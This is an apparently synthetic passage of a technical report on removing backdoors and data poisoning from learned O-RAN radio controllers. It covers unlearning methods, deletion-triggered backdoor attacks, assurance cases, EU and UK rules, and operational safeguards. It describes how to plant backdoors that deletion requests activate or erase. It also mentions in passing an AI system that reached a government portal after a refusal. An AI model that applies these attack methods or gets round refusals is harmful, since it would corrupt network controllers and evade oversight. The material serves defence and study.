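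| Decision | Probability | Direction and relative size of change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to 3 PRBs (the attacker's target) | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Cut to 6 PRBs | 0.08 | +0.08 |
| Keep 30 PRBs (correct) | 0.02 | +0.02 |

Gradient ascent lowers the target's score and raises every other score in proportion to its current probability. The score for 6 PRBs therefore rises four times as fast as the score for 30, and the trigger may then cause a different harmful cut. This cannot happen with only two possible decisions, because moving away from the wrong one always leads to the right one.

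Chapagain and colleagues propose training the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. In their tests on text classifiers, the trigger changed fewer decisions after this training than after existing repairs. The defender needs clean data and must already know the trigger or have reconstructed it, and the method offers no guarantee against other triggers.

Influence-based methods estimate how the weights would have differed without the bad samples. If θ stands for the current weights and n is the number of training samples, the estimate is

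θ′ = θ + (1/n) · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

where the sum covers the bad samples zᵢ and H describes the curvature of the average loss. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, its estimate of normal traffic, which is the average of 100 reports. If 99 true reports average 10 Mbit/s and a false one gives 100, the estimate is 10.9. With a squared-error loss, the formula corrects it to 10.009, very close to the true 10. But if 50 of the reports were false, the formula would only reduce the estimate from 55 to 32.5. The method therefore suits small corrections. Influence estimates can also help to find the poison. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to identify poisoned training samples, which the developer then removes by other means, such as retraining.

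Pruning removes neurons or weights that seem to serve only the backdoor, such as neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. In principle, pruning could find the switch that InfrectroRL builds into a model. Developers often follow pruning with fine-tuning, which is further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone may leave a backdoor in place because clean data do not contain the trigger.

| Method | What the person repairing the model needs | Main weakness |
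|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All the good data and a list of the bad samples | Missed samples can restore the backdoor |
| SISA | The same, plus a model that was trained in shards | Scattered bad samples remove the saving |
| Gradient ascent | The weights, and bad samples or a known trigger | The trigger may cause a different wrong decision |
| Influence-based update | The weights, the bad samples and data for estimating H | Inaccurate for large corrections |
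| Pruning | The weights, and clean data or some bad samples | May remove useful behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | The weights and clean data | May not affect the backdoor |

Only the vendor can make these repairs to a sealed xApp. The repairs help if an honest vendor's data were poisoned, but not if the vendor planted the backdoor.

### When only some of the bad data are known

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer has found only some of the poisoned data. They added a small white patch to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and gave all 500 the same wrong label. They then removed between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images and retrained the model from scratch.

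Retraining did not weaken the backdoor until at least 80% of the poisoned images had been identified. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remained, or 0.2% of the dataset, which is similar to the poisoning budgets that worked against reinforcement-learning policies in Atari games. Fine-tuning on the remaining data also did poorly because the data still contained unidentified poisoned images.

Selective Synaptic Dampening worked against a backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned samples identified. It compares each weight's importance for the known bad samples with its importance for the rest of the data, and shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. This kind of backdoor depends on a few unusual weights, which makes them easy to find. The method failed completely when the labels of half the images in two classes were swapped, because that error was spread over many weights.

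The repair also reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9 percentage points, from 90.5%. A loss that large could do more harm than a rarely used backdoor, since an xApp that decides every 250 ms would make thousands of extra mistakes a day. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reduced the average accuracy loss to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for Selective Synaptic Dampening.

Results for unlearning in general were less encouraging. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several approximate methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove several types of poisoning, even with a large computing budget, and offered little benefit over retraining.

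Later work has not settled the matter. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the developer had identified all the poisoned data, but still found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method maintained the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 wrongly labelled images, but not when removing 5,000. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) presents a method that does not need the original training set. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes the repair as harder when the developer knows a smaller share of the poisoned data.

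All these experiments used classifiers or language models. For a classifier xApp, they suggest that looking for more of the bad data may help as much as choosing a better unlearning method.

### Why a poisoned policy is harder to repair

In reinforcement learning, a false reward also distorts the values of earlier states, because each state's value includes the discounted value of the next. Suppose an attacker adds 10 to the reward at one step, and the preceding states always lead there. The table shows how much the false reward raises the values of those states for an xApp that decides every 250 ms.

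| Time before the false reward | Extra value, γ = 0.9 | Extra value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 10 |
| 1.25 s (5 steps) | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 2.5 s (10 steps) | 3.5 | 9.0 |
| 5 s (20 steps) | 1.2 | 8.2 |

Deleting the false record does not correct these values, because the neural network has already learned them. The records of the earlier steps may be genuine, so a search for false data would not flag them.

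In *UBA-ORL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify a related difficulty. A policy's training targets depend on its own changing value estimates, whereas a classifier's labels are fixed. Unlearning methods for stored reinforcement-learning data therefore usually remove whole episodes, which also keeps the sequence of states intact.

Defenders may not have a list of poisoned steps to remove. Q-Incept keeps its false rewards within the normal range, and Daze changes the simulator without altering the reward function. InfrectroRL edits the weights directly and involves no poisoned data, so unlearning methods that start from bad samples cannot work.

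*PolicyCleanse* (2022) searches for behaviour that activates the backdoor, so it doesn't need a list. It then trains the policy further in its environment to choose the actions with the highest discounted return in those situations. A trusted policy can also supply the correct actions. The method needs a simulator or a safe test network, and it repairs the policy only against the triggers that the search finds.

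TrajDeleter approximates full retraining for policies trained on stored data, and it needs a list of the episodes to forget. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it made 18,000 updates, while full retraining took 500,000 steps. In three tests, forgetting certain episodes with TrajDeleter changed the policy's response to a trigger by 69%, 80% and 91% as much as full retraining did. TrajDeleter was much faster and came fairly close to retraining, but some influence of the deleted data probably remained. The published comparison does not show how well the policies performed afterwards without the trigger.

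### Deletion requests that activate a backdoor

The change in those tests was harmful. Wang and colleagues designed an attack, UBA-ORL, in which unlearning activates a hidden backdoor:

1. The attacker contributes backdoor episodes that contain the trigger, harmful actions and high rewards.
2. The attacker also contributes camouflage episodes with the same trigger and equally high rewards, but good actions.
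3. The developer trains a policy on both, together with ordinary data. The two kinds of episode compete, so the trigger has a limited effect and may pass a test.
4. The attacker asks the developer to delete the camouflage episodes, for example on privacy grounds.
5. The developer complies, and the backdoor episodes now dominate the policy's response to the trigger.

For example, a slicing dataset could contain some records with 19 users that reward cutting the video slice and others that reward keeping it. Deleting the second group would leave only records that reward the harmful cut.

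The researchers tested the attack on two simulated robots, each with three training methods. They made the deletion by exact retraining and, for comparison, deleted the same number of ordinary episodes. The table shows how much the trigger reduced the return. A negative number means the return was higher with the trigger.

| Robot | Training method | Before deletion | After deleting ordinary episodes | After deleting camouflage |
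|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3+BC | 173 | 244 | 934 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 663 | 405 | 1,626 |
| Hopper | IQL | 936 | 787 | 1,110 |
| Walker2d | TD3+BC | 131 | 219 | 786 |
| Walker2d | BCQ | −106 | −303 | 877 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 218 | −154 | 464 |

On average, the share of the return lost to the trigger rose by 23.4 percentage points after the camouflage was deleted, but the effect varied between tests. In the Hopper test with IQL, the trigger already reduced the return by 26% before deletion, so a careful tester could have found it. In the Walker2d test with BCQ, the return with the trigger hardly changed (from 1,822 to 1,777), and the gap grew mainly because the policy did much better without the trigger.

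The attack works only if the developer deletes one batch of a contributor's data and keeps another. Deleting everything from that contributor would prevent it, unless the attacker had contributed the two batches under different names. Wang and colleagues also tuned the amount of poison for each test, which a real attacker might not be able to do. They did not test any defences, but suggest checking how the model responds to possible triggers just before and after each deletion.

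A deletion request can be dangerous even if it covers only genuine data. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025) hid a weak trigger in correctly labelled images from several classes. They then asked the owner to make the model forget clean images. Forgetting them strengthened the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen class. Screening the request for poisoned samples would not have stopped this attack.

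Attackers can also target the speed of unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that carefully chosen training data can slow down some unlearning methods, removing much of their advantage over retraining.

### Why a silent trigger does not prove removal

A common measure of unlearning is the forgetting rate, 1 − (accuracy on the removed data after unlearning / accuracy before). For poisoned data, accuracy means how often the model gives the attacker's label. Suppose a trigger makes an xApp cut a slice to 3 PRBs in 90 of 100 tests. After the repair, the xApp never cuts the slice to 3 PRBs, but it cuts it to 6 in 85 tests. The forgetting rate is 1 and the attack success rate is zero, yet users still lose most of their capacity. A tester should therefore also count how often the model makes the correct decision when the trigger is present.

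A repaired model can make correct decisions when the known trigger is present and still contain the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that a backdoor creates a region in the model's internal values that many different inputs can reach. They compared the average internal values with and without the original trigger, then searched for other small input changes that shifted the values in the same direction. After several defences had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of chance, these alternative triggers still worked more than 90% of the time.

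Part of that success could come from ordinary weaknesses, because evasion attacks also fool models that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that a standard evasion method succeeded about as often, though its changes often moved the internal values in the backdoor's direction. Running the same search on a clean model of the same design would help test a repair. If the repaired model is much easier to push towards the attacker's decision, some of the backdoor probably remains.

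A data supplier can also check whether a developer has removed the data's influence from a model. Li and colleagues describe a method in which the supplier plants a harmless backdoor in its records before handing them over. If the trigger still works after the developer says it has deleted the records, they still influence the model. But a developer that finds the backdoor could remove only that, and few operators would want even a harmless extra backdoor in a controller.

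A clean test result is also weak evidence that a model was never corrupted. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, designed a backdoor that the attacker can remove with a deletion request after using it. An operator that kept only the current version would then have no corrupted model to examine, so operators have good reason to save a copy before carrying out each deletion request.

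### Results from wireless networks

The closest published case to an O-RAN controller is beam selection, in which a base station chooses the direction of a narrow radio beam. A wrong choice can leave a user with a weak signal. Ngo and colleagues cite work in which Z. Zhang and others used unlearning to remove a backdoor from a beam-selection neural network while preserving its normal performance.

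Federated learning makes a corrupted model harder to repair. Each phone or base station trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues explain in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) that the server never sees the raw data, so it cannot easily look for poisoned records. Participants may also have left by the time the server needs their help, and a malicious participant could request deletions that weaken the model.

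Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks*, simulated a repair that removes one user's contribution. The server stores past updates from every user during training. The remaining users then calculate new updates, and the server keeps the direction of each new update but gives it the length of the old one:

corrected update = ‖old update‖ × new update / ‖new update‖

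In the reported comparisons, the method took 8.9% to 10.6% less time than retraining, a small saving given the storage it requires. If the model had a million four-byte weights, storing 100 updates from each of 40 users would take 16 GB. The proof that the method converges assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which neural networks generally do not have. The reported results cover speed but not whether a backdoor survives the repair.

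A literature search found no test of unlearning on an xApp or rApp, on a live O-RAN system or a testbed. *A Survey on Security of Ultra/Hyper Reliable Low Latency Communication* (2024) proposes using unlearning in 6G networks to remove data that attackers have manipulated, but does not test the idea. A first test could use the poisoned slicing policies from MalO-RAN. Their developers could record exactly which training steps they altered, then give only part of that list to the people attempting the repair.

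## Approval, monitoring and fallback in live networks

Neither testing nor repair can rule out harmful decisions by a learned controller. Before running one on a live network, an operator has to decide whether the evidence of its safety is good enough for that use, and how to limit the damage if that evidence proves wrong.

### An assurance case for a slicing xApp

An assurance case documents that decision. It states a claim about the controller, the evidence for it, and the conditions under which the claim lapses. The rail and nuclear industries use similar documents, usually called safety cases.

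A safety claim for an xApp has to specify the networks and attackers it covers, because no evidence could show that the xApp is safe in every network and against every attacker. For the slicing xApp in the first section, a usable claim might be that the waiting time for packets on the low-latency slice never stays above 100 ms for more than two seconds. The claim would apply to one version of the model, in cells of a stated type, with demand on the slice of at most 8 Mbit/s and an attacker who controls no more than one phone. Several smaller claims would support it.

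| Supporting claim | Evidence | Lapses when |
|---|---|---|
| The model divides capacity well in ordinary traffic | Runs on an emulator, then on real radios | Traffic changes, or an update redefines a KPM |
| One phone's false reports cannot cause long delays | Attacks by testers who know the defences | The model gets a new input, or someone publishes a stronger attack |
| The slice always has at least 16 PRBs | A separate program enforces the minimum, and testers count the PRBs the scheduler assigns | Someone changes that program or the base station software |
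| A search found no backdoor | Search results and the vendor's training records | The vendor retrains the model or changes a training tool |
| The cell returns to a fixed split within a second of an alarm | Regular drills | A drill fails, or the RIC platform changes |

The claim about backdoors is the weakest because a search can miss a trigger, so the operator should not rely on it. The 16-PRB minimum carries 8 Mbit/s at the 0.5 Mbit/s per PRB assumed earlier, which protects the slice even if the model contains a backdoor. That protection would fail if poor signal lowered the rate per PRB, so the case also needs a condition on signal quality.

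*AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks* (2024), a presentation by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that test results for these models are hard to assess because they are non-deterministic and keep changing. To deal with the changes, the last column of the table lists the conditions under which the operator has to renew the evidence after an update before the xApp resumes control.

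### What O-RAN specifications require of models

The O-RAN Alliance's security group, WG11, studied threats to AI in 2024. The study added 39 threats, including altered inputs, poisoned data and stolen models, to a catalogue of more than 160 (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025). WG11 then used these threats to write requirements for models.

The 2025 update lists eight mandatory items for AI security, including adversarial training and differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about individual training records. The 2026 update from O-RAN ALLIANCE lists 14. The additions include model distillation, ensembles of models, explainable models and the ability to retrain.

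Most of these items name a method without giving a pass mark. A vendor could train an xApp against only the smallest perturbations and still say it had used adversarial training. The full specification may be more precise than these summaries, but a list of methods cannot show how often a particular model fails.

Tests for models are less developed than tests for software packages. In ETSI's *O-RAN Security Test Specifications* (version 7.0.0, June 2025), the tests for xApps cover the package signature, the format of the xApp's identifier and its certificate. The one short clause on machine learning contains a single test, for data poisoning. There is no separate test for evasion attacks or hidden triggers.

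The O-RAN ALLIANCE's test specification had reached version 13 by July 2026. The alliance reports that most of the changes in that version concern encryption, certificates and the link to the radio unit. Its *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026) describes separate tests for the R1 interface, which cover model training, deployment and discovery. These tests check only whether an rApp can use those services correctly.

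ETSI's edition of the security requirements, version 9.1.0 from June 2025, has clauses on package protection and secure updates but none on machine-learning models. An operator's contract that cited only that edition could leave out the newer requirements for these models.

Several other documents bear on models, but most are studies and set no binding requirements:

- ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) is a technical report, TR 104 051, version 1.1.1 from June 2025.
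- ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), EN 304 223, is a standard for AI in any industry. Version 2.0.0 dates from September 2025. TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* names data poisoning among the threats it addresses.
- 3GPP's *Specification #: 33.877* (2023) is a study of AI security in the radio access network, version 18.0.0 from June 2023. An earlier draft, 3GPP (2022), set its scope as data collection, training, the model's outputs and the feedback on its actions.
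- 3GPP (2024) is a report on managing AI models, TR 28.908, version 18.1.0 from September 2024.
- O-RAN nGRG (2024), from the alliance's research group for future networks, discusses how to test AI in these networks.

### Would the EU AI Act cover a radio controller?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act defines that infrastructure by reference to another EU law that lists public mobile networks, so these networks qualify. It is harder to determine whether a controller is a safety component.

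The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers property or people's health and safety. A recital, which guides interpretation, adds that such components directly protect the infrastructure or people and are not necessary for the system to function. It gives water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres as examples, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

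An ordinary slicing xApp probably falls outside the high-risk category, since its purpose is to share capacity and its failure mostly causes slow service. The case for including it is stronger if the slice carries emergency calls or commands to machinery, because a long delay could then injure someone. An operator that gives an ordinary xApp a safety function changes its intended purpose, and may take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. No court appears to have ruled on a radio controller, so this reading remains uncertain.

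If a controller qualified, its provider would have to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and misleading inputs. The provider could assess its own compliance, so the Act would not guarantee an independent test.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III categories, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

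### Telecoms security law in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom regulates the security of the whole network and has no special category for AI controllers. Its Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires operators to identify and reduce the risk of "security compromises", a term that includes anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality. A controller that gives a network slice too few resources could meet this definition even if nobody attacked the controller and it is not a safety component.

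UK regulations from 2022 require operators to run tests that simulate an attacker's likely techniques and, as far as possible, to do so without warning the staff who would respond. Operators must report significant compromises to the regulator, Ofcom, which can fine them up to 10% of relevant turnover. These rules cover more controllers than the AI Act does, but they give less detail about what to test in a model. In the United States, NSA and CISA's *Open Radio Access Network Security Considerations* (2023) offers non-binding guidance.

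### Safeguards during operation

An operator can introduce a controller in stages and prepare ways to take control back. The safeguards below contain different failures.

| Safeguard | Failures it contains | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trial without control | All of the model's wrong decisions, because another controller acts | Effects of the model's own actions, and triggers that do not appear |
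| Limited rollout | Harm outside the chosen cells | Rare faults, and attackers who wait for the full rollout |
| Hard limits on actions | Extreme commands, whatever their cause | Harmful choices within the limits |
| Monitoring with an automatic response | Lasting failures with visible effects | Short failures, and harm that resembles congestion |
| Return to fixed rules | Further wrong decisions by the model | Jamming, and failures that nobody detects |
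| Restoring an earlier model | Faults that the latest version introduced | Backdoors and weaknesses that both versions share |

In a trial without control, the xApp reads live measurements and records what it would do. The operator can catch some errors directly, such as a proposal to give 8 PRBs, which carry only 4 Mbit/s, to a slice that needs 8 Mbit/s. But like a replay of recorded data, the trial cannot show whether the xApp would recover from its mistake or conflict with another xApp.

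A limited rollout tests the model's real effects in a few cells, but it can miss rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs in each cell once every 100 days on average, and the operator runs the xApp in 10 cells for a week. The expected number of faults is 0.7, so the chance of seeing none is about 50%. Across 1,000 cells, the same fault would occur about ten times a day. The first cells should include busy, rural and border cells, because the operator would learn less about the rest of the network from ten similar ones.

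Hard limits work immediately, without anyone having to recognise the cause of a bad command. Suppose a program outside the xApp guarantees 20 PRBs for video, 2 for sensors and 16 for the low-latency slice, which leaves the xApp 12 to distribute. If a backdoor tries to cut video to 3 PRBs, video still gets 20. If video users need 12 Mbit/s, the slice falls 17% short instead of 88%. However, the xApp can no longer move most of the capacity when demand changes, so tighter limits reduce both the possible harm and the benefit of a learned controller.

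A monitor takes time to respond. Suppose the xApp cuts the low-latency slice to 8 PRBs while demand is 8 Mbit/s, and the monitor waits for four bad reports in a row, which takes one second. The queue grows to 4 Mbit in that time. If the fallback then gives the slice 18 PRBs, the queue drains at 1 Mbit/s, so the disruption lasts about five seconds in total. An alarm after a single bad report would be faster but would also react to ordinary bursts of traffic. The monitor also needs its own source of data, such as the scheduler's record of PRBs, because false entries in the shared data layer could mislead both the xApp and the monitor.

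After an alarm, the cell can return to a fixed split, such as 28 PRBs for video, 4 for sensors and 18 for the low-latency slice. This split does not depend on measurements, so false reports cannot change it. It wastes capacity when demand differs from the plan. An attacker who can set off alarms could also keep the learned controller switched off, though this is usually less harmful than letting the attacker steer the controller.

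Restoring an earlier model is the least certain safeguard. It works well against a bad update, and version 15 of the O-RAN security requirements, from July 2026, strengthens the rules on rollbacks and failed updates. But the earlier model may contain the same backdoor, especially if the vendor trained both versions on the same poisoned data or with the same infected tool, as in the TrojanentRL attack. It may also process KPMs incorrectly if their definitions have changed since it was trained. It is therefore safer to return to the fixed split first and test the earlier model before giving it control. A model from another vendor, trained on separate data, is less likely to share the backdoor but needs its own assurance case.

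### Operators and vendors on independent testing

When the O-RAN ALLIANCE polled its operator members in early 2025, their security priorities included a programme to certify O-RAN products, with tests that third parties could run. The other priorities concerned encryption, the link to the radio unit, zero trust, cloud security and certificates. None of the priorities was specifically about trained models. A priorities document from Deutsche Telekom (2023) had a similar emphasis. For the near-real-time RIC, it focused on securing interfaces and on authenticating and authorising xApps.

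The resulting programme has started with the radio unit, hardware that runs no xApps. O-RAN ALLIANCE published a security assurance scheme for it in July 2026. The alliance's plans for 2026 also included schemes for the distributed unit and the management system, but not for the near-real-time RIC.

Vendors acknowledge that model security lags behind interface security. Ericsson's *Securing an open AI-driven mobile network* describes the protection of open interfaces as mature but places AI security in an "early, formative phase". Ericsson sells complete networks and may gain if operators distrust other companies' applications, but ETSI's edition contains only one machine-learning test, which supports Ericsson's assessment. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *AI RAN for 6G* (2026) summarises a US government meeting in February 2026 at which test-equipment makers Viavi and Keysight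 discussed how to test AI in open networks. Both companies would profit from a testing requirement.

The industry association TM Forum urges operators to limit the authority of language-model agents and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). It is also developing a certificate with the consultancy Accenture, according to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*. The certificate concerns a company's governance of AI, so it would be weak evidence about any particular model.

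### The public incident record

As of December 2026, no attack on a learned controller in a commercial mobile network appears to be publicly documented. Researchers used simulators, emulators and laboratories for the attacks described in earlier sections. The closest public cases involve other systems. For example, Pearce mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its first request was refused.

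The absence of known cases is weak evidence that controllers are safe, partly because few may be in live use. Many incidents would also fall outside reporting rules. Operators in the EU and UK must report only significant incidents, with an early warning due in the EU within 24 hours of learning of one. A backdoor that slowed one slice in a few cells for 20 seconds would probably not meet that threshold, and the operator might record it as congestion. Regulators also keep many individual reports confidential.

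The O-RAN Alliance runs a public programme for researchers to report vulnerabilities. The Alliance says the programme covers the O-RAN specifications and the prototype software of the O-RAN Software Community, so it would not collect failures of commercial xApps. In the statements above, no operator or vendor commits to publishing such failures.

The same update reports that successful attacks on telecoms networks by malicious insiders working for foreign states increased in 2024, though it does not connect any of them to a learned controller. To recognise an attack involving such a controller afterwards, an operator would need records of the model version, its inputs and its commands, and an independent record of what the base station did.
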